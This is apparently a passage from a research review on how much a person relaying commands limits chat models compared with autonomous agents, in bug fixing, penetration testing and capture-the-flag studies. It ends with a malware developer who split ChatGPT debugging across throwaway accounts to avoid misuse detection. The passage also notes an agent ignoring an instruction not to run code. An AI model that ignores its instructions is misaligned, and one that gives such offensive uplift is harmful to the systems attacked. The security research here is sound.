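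Claude Code fixed 65.5% of the bugs with execution and 63.5% without it, and Codex fixed 74% and 73.5%. Claude Code took about half as long without execution. It sometimes ignored the instruction not to run code, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 of the bugs with the test commands blocked. Claude Code fixed 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run everything. With samples of this size, a real difference of several points could go unnoticed.

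Each task described the bug, so the agents already had some of the information a run would have produced. Their own tests were also unreliable. Among the bugs that an agent tested but failed to fix in either condition, its tests passed at least once for 81% of bugs with Claude Code and for all of them with Codex. The models may also have seen some of these public bugs in training, although the two conditions seldom produced identical fixes.

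Without execution, the agents could still search the project, open files and edit them through the agent loop, so the result does not mean that a chat window is almost as good as an agent. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per bug in 7,745 public records of agents at work, while the Nemotron models mentioned earlier took about 40 to 70 turns on similar problems. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a person relaying such a job would spend most of the handoffs on finding and reading code.

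### What a relay keeps and what it loses

Pasting error messages back to a chat model gives it the part of an agent's advantage that comes from the content of the feedback, apart from occasional mistakes in passing it along. In most of these experiments that part is modest, around 5 to 10 points, and getting it takes only a few pastes per bug.

Pasting errors by hand loses most of the advantage of quick, automated repetition. With feedback and three attempts, the untrained Llama 3.1 70B solved 27.5% of the CodeContests problems in Gehring and colleagues' main test. With 100 attempts, from which the researchers could submit the ten most promising programs, it solved 50.3%. Software can make and check 100 attempts unattended, but a person spending 45 seconds on each would need 75 minutes per problem.

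If a program is short and has an automatic test, a user can recover some of this in one handoff by asking for ten versions and a script that tries them all. This doesn't work if a person has to judge each result, or if each attempt changes the system it runs on.

Benchmarks probably understate how much feedback helps when the work depends on details of a particular computer. In the expenses example, fresh attempts would have helped much less than the folder listing. An attacker in an unfamiliar network depends on such output even more.

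## The 2023 studies in which people typed the model's commands

When someone tries to break into an unfamiliar computer, each command depends on what the last one printed. In 2023 two research groups tested how well chat models could direct this work while people ran the commands. One group used penetration tests, authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and the other used capture-the-flag puzzles.

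The scores are out of date because current models are far stronger. GPT-4 solved 5 of the first group's 13 practice machines, while an autonomous agent with newer models solved up to 12 of them in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* GPT-4 failed to solve one of the second group's cryptography puzzles in all ten automated runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it in about 24 minutes in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). By February 2026, the best models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute could solve nearly all puzzles of medium to high difficulty, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). The 2023 studies are still useful because they describe what the people typing the commands did and how the attempts failed.

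### Testers under orders not to help

*PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 13 deliberately vulnerable machines, seven easy, four medium and two hard, from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms where people practise penetration testing. The researchers divided the standard solution for each machine into subtasks, 182 in all, so that a model could earn credit for partial progress. Three certified penetration testers independently worked through the machines to check the subtasks.

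The researchers then tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and Google's model through its chatbot Bard. A tester gave the model the machine's address and asked for the next step. The tester kept passing commands and results between the two by hand until the model solved the machine or got stuck.

The testers held a professional certificate in penetration testing, but they had to run each command as the model wrote it, even if they saw an obvious mistake, and return the result without comment. The researchers also told the models to avoid scanners that carry out most of a test by themselves.

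There were some exceptions. If a step needed a program with a graphical interface, the tester operated it from experience and described each action and its result. Testers also summarised images, because the models could only read text. If the model wrote a command for an older version of a tool, the tester adapted it to the installed version. A novice would have had to paste the error message back and use another turn, and might not have been able to operate the graphical programs at all.

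| Model | Easy machines solved (of 7) | Medium (of 4) | Hard (of 2) | Subtasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95 (52%) |
| Bard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 (23%) |

GPT-4 completed 71% of the subtasks on easy machines, 42% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones. The hard machines contained services that looked vulnerable but were not, and standard tools did not work on their real weaknesses.

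Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, notes that only one of the 13 machines was released after the models' training data ended, so the models may have been trained on published solutions to the rest. Deng and colleagues had asked the models whether they knew the machines, but Henke doubts that this check is reliable.

### How the attempts failed

Deng and colleagues sorted the failures in 195 trials by cause. The counts add up to 285 because a trial could fail for several reasons.

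| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scanning output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not write a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

Lost session context means that the model no longer used an earlier finding. In 2023 GPT-4 could take in at most 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the version. A tool that searches a website for hidden pages can print thousands of tokens. Once the conversation exceeded the limit, the oldest results dropped out, even if a later step needed them.

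The models also gave too much weight to the latest result. They kept suggesting ways into one service on the machine until they had no new ones, and by then had often lost track of the others. Human testers compare the possible routes and take the most promising one. The three models suggested brute-forcing passwords 235 times when the standard solution didn't require it.

When the model gave a false command, it had often chosen a suitable tool but set the options wrongly. Sometimes it named a tool that does not exist. GPT-4 did this less than the other two models, and it failed to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a weakness) almost as often as its memory failed.

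### A task tree to replace the lost memory

Deng and colleagues built a tool, PentestGPT, to deal with these failures. A person still ran the commands and returned the results, but the tool divided the model's work among three separate conversations. One kept the overall plan, another turned a single task from the plan into commands, and a third shortened long output.

The plan was a task tree, a nested list of everything the model had tried, found or still had to do. One branch might record that the machine runs a website and a file-transfer service. Entries beneath it might record that anyone can log in to the file-transfer service and that nobody has yet searched the website for hidden pages. The tree is much shorter than the raw output, so it can stay in the model's context after the output no longer fits.

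Each turn had four steps:

1. The planning conversation added the latest result to the tree.
2. It checked that only entries at the lowest level had changed, since the result of one command should not rewrite the whole plan. If anything else had changed, the model had to redo the update.
3. It listed the tasks that were still open and chose the one most likely to lead to a break-in.
4. A fresh conversation broke that task into smaller steps and wrote the commands for the person to run.

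One practice machine shows why this helped. It had a file-transfer service that accepted uploads and a website that displayed the same files, and breaking in required using both. GPT-4 on its own found the upload weakness but never connected it with the website. PentestGPT examined both services, found that the files were identical, and solved the machine.

With GPT-4, the tool solved 8 of the 13 machines, compared with 5 for GPT-4 alone, and completed 58.6% more subtasks. It made little difference on the hard machines, because a better plan does not make up for missing knowledge of specific weaknesses. Most of the gain came from the planning tree. When the researchers removed it, the tool completed only 53.6% as many subtasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone. Removing the part that shortened output had little effect.

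The researchers also tried PentestGPT five times on each of ten machines then active on HackTheBox. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts and solved five machines at least once, at a cost of $131.50 in model fees. (The paper's introduction gives four machines, but the results for each machine show five.) On the 21 puzzles of picoMini, an earlier student contest, it solved nine at least once in five attempts. Those nine puzzles add up to 1,400 points (the introduction gives 1,500), which would have ranked 24th among 248 teams.

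Counts based on 13 machines are not very stable. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which has the same first author, retested the original PentestGPT design with newer models. The design solved five machines with GPT-4o, three fewer than the 2023 paper reported with the older GPT-4, and seven with GPT-5. The later paper also found that competing designs differed less as the models improved, and it describes PentestGPT's summarising component as a workaround for short context limits.

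### Which failures came from the relay

The list of causes has no category for testers' mistakes, so it can't show how often they pasted the wrong thing. The testers were professionals working to a strict protocol, and they probably made few such mistakes. The listed causes seem to be mainly failures of the model.

An agent loop that kept GPT-4's whole conversation would have run into the same context limit and lost the same results. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* examined 200 failed runs from five systems, some of them autonomous, and attributed 18% of the failures to forgotten context. A person relaying the commands could have helped by keeping notes and reminding the model of them, but the 2023 protocol ruled this out.

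The model also caused the false commands, although a relay adds work to each one because the person has to run it and return the error. In the 2026 paper, PentestGPT's success rate on a set of web puzzles rose from 27% to 38% after it received the missing documentation for its tools.

Having a person relay commands and output may have contributed more to the failed exploits. Deng and colleagues note that the models struggled to write correct exploit code within a limited number of tries, and software can make many more tries than a person is willing to carry out. The relay also affected results on graphical screens, which the tester had to describe to the model in words, but text-only models could not have read the screens in an agent loop either.

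Henke tested the relay more directly by using GPT-4o both with and without it. In June 2024, a person copied the model's commands from ChatGPT into a terminal and pasted the output back unchanged. Henke also built a GPT-4o agent that ran its own commands. Each method had two hours on each of three HackTheBox machines, all released after the model's training data ended.

In their best runs, the relay completed 12 of 63 subtasks and the agent 13. Neither solved a machine. The agent had extra help, including a web search tool and a library of security documents, so the one-subtask difference probably doesn't understate the advantage of automation.

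The relay got almost as far as the automated method, even though the two-hour limit included the time spent on handoffs. Both methods stalled early, often because the model identified the right next step but couldn't carry it out, so faster turns would only have produced more failed attempts. The time saved by automation matters more when a model can solve the whole machine.

The agent sometimes kept repeating a failing task, and one such run accounted for almost half of the $96.20 spent on the agent. It also sometimes acted as if it were already inside the target machine when it was still working on its own machine. By comparison, a month of ChatGPT Plus cost $20 and allowed 80 messages an hour, which is also the most that a person taking 45 seconds per handoff could send.

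Lovelace and colleagues reran PentestGPT with a newer model in 2026 and found that the stalled attempts looked more like failures of planning than of memory.

### Puzzles from a student contest

The second group worked at New York University, which runs an annual security contest called CSAW. In November 2023, one challenge in the contest required students to solve puzzles by getting a language model to produce the solutions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed eight teams' results and then tested several models on the same collection of puzzles.

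The teams had one to three members, and all used ChatGPT. They could search the web, talk to one another and use other software to examine the puzzle files, but the solution had to come from the model, with a transcript to prove it. They solved between 2 and 12 of the 26 puzzles, about six on average.

These students did much more than pass messages along. In one puzzle, a list of numbers hid a QR code, and both teams that solved it told ChatGPT to turn the numbers into a QR image. Another team went through the files of an Android app one at a time, asking ChatGPT what each did, and asked for a program only when the team understood how the files fitted together. The scores therefore reflect the students' skill as well as ChatGPT's, and probably also how many puzzles each team had time to attempt.

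The researchers then set up two procedures of their own. In the first, which they call human-in-the-loop, a person gave the model the puzzle and its files, ran the program the model wrote, and returned any error message. Three wrong answers in a row counted as failure. GPT-4 solved 11 of 21 puzzles this way, Claude solved 6, and Bard solved 2.

In the automated procedure, software ran the model's commands in an isolated environment with the usual security tools. The model could also check whether it had found the right flag, or give up. Each attempt lasted up to 30 rounds, and each message or command from the model counted as one round. GPT-4 solved 12 of 26 puzzles, GPT-3.5 solved 6, and the open-weight model Mixtral solved 5.

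The paper includes the log from one of the easiest puzzles, in which the flag was stored as plain text inside a program. GPT-4 checked the file type, used a tool to recover the program's code, and read the flag from it. This took 22 seconds, about half the time assumed here for a single handoff.

### Why the two GPT-4 scores do not compare

The result was 11 of 21 with a person and 12 of 26 without one. The two procedures differed in too many other ways to conclude from these results that the person made little difference.

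The two procedures used different sets of puzzles. The set of 21 left out one very easy puzzle and the four web puzzles, whose websites the models in that procedure could not reach. GPT-4 solved at least one web puzzle in the automated procedure, so it solved at most 11 of the 21 shared puzzles there.

They also gave the model different numbers of chances. The software ran every puzzle ten times, while the person stopped after three wrong answers in a row, although the researchers sometimes restarted the conversation. The paper reports how often GPT-4's automated attempts succeeded in five of the six categories, which makes it possible to estimate what a single attempt at each puzzle would have achieved:

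| Category | Puzzles | Successful attempts | Expected solves in one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Attacks on running programs | 6 | 36.6% | 2.2 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 53.3% | 3.2 |
| Web | 4 | 16% | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | | 7.6 |

Without the two forensics puzzles, a single pass would have solved about 8 of 24 on average, so much of the automated score came from repeated passes.

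The person's role is unclear too. Shao and colleagues describe it in one place as returning error messages, and in another as giving hints and corrections based on security expertise. This difference can determine whether the model succeeds. On one puzzle, the model DeepSeek Coder failed after automatic feedback but wrote a correct program once someone asked it to generate an image with its Python code. That request included information about what the answer should look like, which no error message would have contained.

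The paper's labels conflict. The title of the table with the 21 puzzles names the automated procedure, and the text once attributes the score of 11 to that procedure. But both appear in the section on work with a person, and the automated results have their own section with different totals, so the 11 most likely belongs to the human-in-the-loop procedure.

The study's breakdown of automated failures is easier to interpret. GPT-4 gave up or returned nothing in 37% of its failures and submitted a wrong flag in 29%. Another 25% came from commands it had written incorrectly, even though the software automatically returned the results quickly and in full.

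Shao and colleagues also compared the automated scores with those of 1,176 teams in the ordinary contest, where GPT-4 would have ranked 135th. Such a ranking depends heavily on the mix of puzzles. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that, on a later collection of 200 puzzles from the same contest series, the best score in the paper that introduced the collection was 5%, also with GPT-4.

### Carrying and guiding

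A person working with the model can relay its commands and return the results unchanged, or guide it by choosing what to try next, pointing out a mistake or giving a hint. Deng and colleagues' testers mostly relayed commands and results. The contest teams did both, and the people in Shao and colleagues' human-in-the-loop procedure seem to have done both too.

To measure the effect of guidance alone, a study needs software to relay commands and output in both conditions and a person to guide the model in only one. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *AutoPenBench*. They built 33 vulnerable systems, 22 based on course exercises and 11 on publicly known weaknesses in real software. An agent using GPT-4o ran its own commands throughout.

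In the autonomous condition, the agent received the whole task at the start. In the assisted condition, a person gave it one subtask at a time, such as finding the target or getting in under a particular account. The agent worked on the subtask until it judged that it had finished or reached a limit, then wrote a report. The person read the report and set the next subtask, which could be to correct a mistake.

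| Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with a person guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Course exercises | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Known weaknesses in real software | 1 of 11 (9%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| All | 7 of 33 (21%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

Guidance tripled the number of solved tasks. On the real software, the agent identified the right weakness in about half of the tasks alone and in all of them with guidance. The person's directions apparently kept it from settling on the first thing its scan found.

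Gioacchini and colleagues think some of the gain came from the software clearing the agent's working memory after each subtask and keeping only the report, which removed useless text. PentestGPT's task tree similarly kept the essentials in view without advice from a person. The people giving directions also probably knew the solutions, since the researchers had built the tasks. An attacker facing an unknown network would have less guidance to give.

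The conditions in these studies can be sorted by who ran the commands and who chose the next step. Scores are comparable only within a study, except that the scores in Shao and colleagues' study are not comparable even with each other.

| Study and condition | Who ran the commands | Who chose the next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Person | Model | 5 of 13 machines |
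| Henke, ChatGPT | Person | Model | 12 of 63 subtasks |
| Henke, agent | Software | Model | 13 of 63 subtasks |
| Shao and colleagues, human-in-the-loop | Person | Model, with some hints | 11 of 21 puzzles |
| Shao and colleagues, automated | Software | Model | 12 of 26 puzzles |
| Gioacchini and colleagues, autonomous | Software | Model | 7 of 33 tasks |
| Gioacchini and colleagues, assisted | Software | Person and model | 21 of 33 tasks |

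With models of this generation, who chose the next step seems to have mattered much more than who ran the commands. Henke's two methods differed by one subtask in 63, while guidance in *AutoPenBench* raised the success rate by 42 percentage points. The evidence on who ran the commands is thin, because it comes from three machines that neither method could solve.

When a chat model cannot execute code, the user has to relay commands and output by hand. This takes a skilled attacker and a novice the same amount of time, but the skilled attacker can correct the model at every turn, while the novice can offer little guidance. Because the certified testers were told not to help the model, their results are probably a little too high for a novice, who could not have adapted the commands or operated the graphical programs, and too low for an expert who was free to intervene.

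Guidance probably helps stronger models less, because they need fewer hints. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, the participants' prompting was a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning. When the model knows more than the user, the user's interference can make the result worse, so a novice may do best to relay all the commands and output without adding anything.

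## Relayed and autonomous penetration testing compared, 2025–2026

The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies stalled so early that it mattered little who ran their commands. Newer models can break into a whole machine, so the time saved by not waiting for a person could now matter more. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a system that relied on a person to run its commands with one that ran its own. The autonomous system usually did better, but the systems also differed in scaffold, model or both, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing the person.

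### A relayed open-weight model and an autonomous Claude

Lovelace and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, tested two versions of PentestGPT. The older version works like the 2023 original, in which a person runs the commands. The researchers used it with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on university hardware. The operator returned the full output, including errors, and never chose an action, corrected the model or changed its plan.

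The newer version, which used Claude Opus 4.8, works without a person. A supervisor model chooses the next task, and a separate model session carries it out with tools. An ordinary program checks each plan and accepts a finding only if it is an exact excerpt from real output, which keeps the model from building on findings it made up.

Both versions attacked three public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has several weaknesses, any of which can provide a way in. Bob and Tr0ll each require a chain of steps, which the researchers divided into 14 subtasks. They counted a subtask only if the transcript contained direct evidence of it.

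| Machine | System | Trials solved | Subtasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Relayed Kimi | 5 of 5 | Not scored | About 4 minutes of reasoning |
| Metasploitable 2 | Autonomous Claude | 3 of 3 | Not scored | 2.2 to 11.5 minutes in total |
| Bob | Relayed Kimi | 0 of 1 | 7 of 14 | 155.8 minutes of reasoning |
| Bob | Autonomous Claude | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 | 26.7 minutes in total |
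| Tr0ll | Relayed Kimi | 0 of 2 | 9 and 7 of 14 | 68.3 minutes of reasoning |
| Tr0ll | Autonomous Claude | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 | 21.3 minutes in total |

The times for Bob and Tr0ll are averages where there was more than one trial. The four minutes for Metasploitable 2 is the average number of reasoning cycles (2.4) multiplied by the average time per cycle (99.3 seconds).

### Why handoffs do not explain the time gap

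On Bob, the relayed system took 155.8 minutes, almost six times as long as the autonomous system's 26.7, and still failed. The relayed system's time includes only the periods between the arrival of a result and the end of the model's reasoning about it. It excludes the person's work and the time the commands took to run, so the person did not cause the difference. The autonomous system's time includes everything.

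The time formula gives an idea of what the handoffs would have added. Kimi went through 32 cycles on Bob, so m was about 4.9 minutes. A cycle can include more than one command, so a full minute is a reasonable guess for the handoff time h:

relay time / agent time = 1 + h/(m + x) ≤ 1 + 1/4.9 ≈ 1.2

At one minute each, handoffs would have added 32 minutes, or about a fifth, to Kimi's reasoning time. On Tr0ll, where Kimi reasoned for about 2.8 minutes per cycle, they would have added just over a third. The autonomous Claude runs on Bob took 129 minutes less than Kimi's reasoning alone.

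Kimi was slow partly because it reasoned for a long time in each cycle and partly because it stalled and never finished. The 155.8 minutes are therefore how long it ran, not a completion time.

Metasploitable 2 allows a fairer comparison because both systems solved it. Kimi's four minutes, plus a one-minute handoff for each of two or three cycles, comes to six or seven minutes, not counting the time the commands took to run. The autonomous trials took 2.2 to 11.5 minutes. A relay can be about as fast as an agent when the model needs so few cycles.

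### Where the attempts stalled

Lovelace and colleagues found that Kimi kept varying a failed tactic in all three stalled trials. On Bob, it got onto the machine, then spent about six cycles varying one way to gain full control. It never found the passwords that would have worked. In the first Tr0ll trial, it found a file whose name was the password, but tried the file's contents instead. It then guessed passwords for about ten cycles.

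In the second Tr0ll trial, Kimi repeated earlier analysis as if it were new. Later it mistook part of a URL for a memory address and was still investigating it in a debugger when the trial ended.

In each trial, the transcript already contained findings that pointed to a way forward, and the operator had returned them in full. Faster handoffs would mostly have given Kimi more chances to repeat its mistakes. A person free to give advice might have helped by pointing out that ten cycles of password guessing had achieved nothing.

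The repeated analysis on Tr0ll looks like a memory failure, and the older version kept only about forty messages of the conversation. To test whether better memory would help, the researchers gave both systems notes on what they had already examined. On Metasploitable 2, the notes left Kimi's average number of cycles unchanged but nearly tripled its reasoning time per cycle. The autonomous system solved every machine with or without the notes. These results are weak evidence about long attacks, because the autonomous system never lost track of its findings on these short targets.

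The autonomous system stalled too when the researchers gave it a longer target, a HackTheBox machine called Enigma. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and allowed 60 supervisor decisions. All three runs used up the limit without getting into the machine. Each run spent 24 to 26 tasks on listing what the machine offered and 27 to 32 on testing it. The final records of two runs contained no attempt to exploit a weakness. The third contained four, which all failed. (A crash of the target also erased one planned attempt from the records.)

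The system could run commands without waiting for anyone and did not repeat tasks it had forgotten, but it kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions. Removing the person therefore doesn't solve the planning problem, at least on a target this long.

### What else differed between the systems

Lovelace and colleagues say their comparison can't identify a cause. The model, the scaffold, the way commands ran, the degree of autonomy and the memory all differed. Kimi ran only in the older scaffold and Claude only in the newer one, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the scaffold.

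Each condition had only one to five trials, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the choice of system made no difference, the one failure in four trials on Bob would have had a 1 in 4 chance of being Kimi's, and the two failures in five trials on Tr0ll would have had a 1 in 10 chance of both being Kimi's. The chance of both outcomes together would be 1 in 40.

Public walkthroughs exist for all three machines, so the solutions may have been in either model's training data. The researchers also excluded trials that ended for outside reasons, such as refusals by Claude before Anthropic had approved their access. An attacker without approval would face those refusals.

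Kimi required no approval, but because it is an open-weight model, it could also have run in an agent loop. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a relay can achieve than of what an AI company can prevent.

### Replacing the person with direct tool calls

In *AutoPentester*, Ginige, Niroshan and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing only one thing between the systems they compared. They adapted PentestGPT's planning tree and added software that extracts the commands from the model's reply, runs them and returns the output. They tested AutoPentester and PentestGPT three times on each of ten HackTheBox machines, six easy and four medium. AutoPentester used GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers calculated both systems' costs at that model's prices.

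| Average per machine | PentestGPT, with a person | AutoPentester |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 47.2% | 59.9% |
| Steps | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Human interventions | 15.4 | 1.1 |
| Repetitive loops | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Incomplete commands | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Time | 20.3 minutes | 34.9 minutes |
| Model fees | $9.61 | $13.47 |

AutoPentester completed more subtasks than PentestGPT on eight of the ten machines and needed about 16% fewer steps. (The paper's figure of 18.7% is how many more steps PentestGPT took.) AutoPentester finished only two of the machines completely. On four other machines, where the aim was to find as many planted weaknesses as possible, it found 98% on average and PentestGPT found 70%.

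AutoPentester, the automated system, took 72% longer than the relayed one. Some security tools, such as Metasploit, keep a session open and respond after varying delays, so Ginige and colleagues had their software wait a long time even after quick commands. A person can see that a command has finished and move on at once. Better software could remove most of this delay, but the result shows that a person can run commands faster than an inefficient scaffold. The researchers point out that AutoPentester can run outside working hours, so it may still save a tester time.

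The PentestGPT results also provide a rough check on the handoff time. The tests averaged 20.3 minutes and 15.4 interventions, or 79 seconds per intervention. If the recorded time covers the whole test, those 79 seconds include the model's reply and the command's running time as well as the person's work, so the average handoff must have been shorter, which is consistent with the 45 seconds assumed here.

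AutoPentester's lead in completed subtasks came from more than direct execution. It also had a library of hacking guides, a module that detected repetition, and a model that checked results and corrected commands. The researchers switched these components on and off in tests on one easy machine, Lame. With only the new planner, the system completed 42% of the subtasks. Adding the library and the repetition detector, neither of which runs commands, raised this to 92%.

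The person using PentestGPT did more than relay commands and output, and Ginige and colleagues counted interventions such as completing an unfinished command or describing a web page in words. They also left out the picoCTF puzzles that Deng and colleagues had used to test PentestGPT, because they found that the tool needed substantial hints to match the published results. On one of those puzzles, it produced a solution only after a person suggested an approach and divided up the task.

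AutoPentester did not finish eight machines. It chose the wrong strategy on four, lacked knowledge of the necessary attack on two, and could not navigate a graphical website on the other two. A person in the loop could have helped most directly with the websites.

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Its automated system succeeded in 84% of its attacks on Metasploitable 2, compared with 19% for PentestGPT. Lovelace and colleagues' relayed version of PentestGPT solved the same machine in all five trials, but the tasks differed. Li and colleagues tested attacks on seven services, while Lovelace and colleagues accepted any way into the machine. Li and colleagues' system also had modules to correct invented command names and remember failed attempts. A low PentestGPT score can therefore reflect the task and the scaffold as much as the person running the commands.

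### The same model in different scaffolds

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports results for several systems using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which helps to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. The tests were 104 web puzzles, the 13 machines from the 2023 study, and a simulated company network with five computers.

| System | Web puzzles solved | Machines solved (of 13) | Network computers compromised (of 5) |
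|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| Basic agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The basic agent ran its own commands and did about as well as the original PentestGPT, which was designed for a person to run them. It is unclear whether people ran PentestGPT's commands in this evaluation. If they did, the result would be strong evidence that the executor matters little. The paper says that the older systems kept their original ways of using tools, but PentestGPT accounted for 2,124 of the evaluation's runs, a lot to relay by hand, so software may have taken the person's place.

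The comparison between the basic agent and PentestGPT v2 avoids this problem because software ran the commands in both. Better tool interfaces raised the score on the web puzzles from 54% to 68%, a new way of choosing between lines of attack raised it to 77%, and better memory raised it to 85%. Scaffold improvements can therefore add 31 points without a change of model or executor. Comparing an old relayed scaffold with a new autonomous one probably measures mostly this kind of improvement, along with any difference between the models.

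### Speed figures from the makers of an agent

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger speed differences. It calls human execution the bottleneck in PentestGPT and presents its authors' own agent, CAI, as the solution. It reports that CAI works 11 times as fast as people overall and 3,600 times as fast on specific tasks. Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and offers it partly under a proprietary licence, although the paper declares no competing interests. The lead author also co-wrote the original PentestGPT paper.

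The comparison is between CAI and human experts, so it does not measure how much time a relay adds. Across 54 capture-the-flag puzzles, CAI needed about 31 hours and the experts needed 355. The experts spent 88% of their time on reverse engineering, forensics and robotics. The robotics time is exactly 84 hours, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. Without these three categories, the totals are 31 hours for CAI and 42 for the experts, so CAI was only about 1.4 times as fast. It was slower than the experts at cryptography and at attacks on running programs.

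Even on the forensics puzzles, where CAI was far ahead of unaided experts, a relay would probably have kept most of the advantage. CAI took 7.2 minutes, compared with about 113 hours for the experts. If a person had made 100 handoffs of 45 seconds each, the total would have risen to about 82 minutes. That is more than 11 times as long as CAI took alone, but still only about one-eightieth of the experts' time.

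### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that uses one current model and one scaffold and changes only who runs the commands. Henke came closest by using GPT-4o in both conditions, but the agent had extra tools and a different scaffold. A person also checked the agent's shell commands for safety, so its runs still included some human delay.

Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models in the same autonomous scaffold next. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, but it would not isolate the effect of the person who relays the messages. Developers now have little commercial reason to study the relay. The current version of Deng and colleagues' tool uses Claude Code or Codex to run the tests, with no person in the loop.

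The experiment would need at least three conditions, with the same model, prompt, tools and memory in each:

- Software runs each command and returns the output immediately.
- A person runs each command and pastes the output, without giving advice.
- Software runs each command but holds back the output for as long as the person typically took.

Comparing the two software conditions would show the effect of the delay, and comparing the person with the delayed software would show the effect of copying mistakes and omissions. The researchers could also record the real output on the person's computer and compare it with what the person pasted, which would give the first direct estimate of the error rate p in the model of handoff errors.

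The result would depend on how the researchers limited each attempt. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for breaking into a website and stops every task after two hours. At the average pace in *TraceLab*, about 28 seconds per step, an agent could take roughly 250 steps in two hours, so it would reach the step limit first. A relay that added 45 seconds to each step could take only about 98 steps before running out of time. A limit on steps alone would show whether relaying makes the model less capable, and a time limit would show how much the delay matters.

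The targets should have no public solutions. In 2025, PentestGPT v2 attempted 13 newly released HackTheBox machines before solutions were available and solved ten. Machines like these would suit the experiment if the model solves them some of the time. If it always succeeds or always fails, the choice of executor cannot change the score.

The experiment would also need far more trials than these studies usually run. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same target. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% was uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Erdem cites a survey that found most earlier work used one to ten runs per model. Patel, Almaiah and colleagues (2026), in *PentestChain*, plan to rerun PentestGPT for comparison with at least ten trials per configuration, but ten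 would reveal only very large differences.

A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the success rate and d is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If the model succeeds about half the time, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 100 runs per condition, and detecting 10 points takes about 400. At 40 turns per run and 45 seconds per handoff, 400 relayed runs would take a person 200 hours, not counting time spent waiting for the model. Scoring subtasks as well as complete solutions would provide more information per run and could reduce the number of runs needed.

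## Malware developers who used ChatGPT and Gemini as debuggers

Researchers could read every transcript from the penetration tests, but most of what is known about real attackers comes from AI companies, which search their own traffic for misuse, ban the accounts involved and publish some of the cases. In three cases from 2025, two described by OpenAI and one by Google, malware developers took their faulty code to a chat model.

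The companies mention "debugging" and "troubleshooting" but seldom reproduce the messages, so it is rarely clear whether a user pasted a traceback. Some of the faults, such as failed connections, normally show up only when a program runs, so the developers had presumably run the code on their own machines and reported the result.

### One improvement per account

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who hid Windows malware in a counterfeit copy of Crosshair-X, a popular program that draws an aiming mark over video games. Anyone who downloaded the copy from a public code repository and ran it also started the malware, which could steal login details and give the developer remote access.

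The developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small improvement. They then abandoned the account and opened another.

Several requests were for debugging. In one conversation, the developer gave the model code that failed to make a secure web request and asked it to fix the code. Other requests concerned errors with the certificates used for encrypted web traffic and errors in code meant to notify the developer of each new victim. The developer also asked for new features, including help with avoiding antivirus software.

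A developer can change accounts without losing much progress. A new chat contains nothing from the old ones, but the program contains most of what the model needs, so the developer can continue by pasting in the latest version. Suppose each improvement takes four 45-second handoffs, or three minutes, and the developer spends another three minutes opening a new account for it. The new accounts double the developer's time, but 50 improvements still take only five hours.

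Dividing the work this way makes each conversation look more innocent, since any programmer might ask for help with a web request. OpenAI still found the accounts through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but it does not explain how it connected them. It could have compared the code, since successive versions of a program share most of their text. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company hosting the repository to take it down.

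OpenAI concluded that the developer had used ChatGPT to work faster, and that this had exposed the operation quickly, apparently in its early stages. The malware had already been released, however. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and OpenAI thinks the malware was probably already in use. OpenAI found no sign of wide distribution, which may be because of the takedown or because few players wanted the counterfeit program.

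### The same code in many conversations

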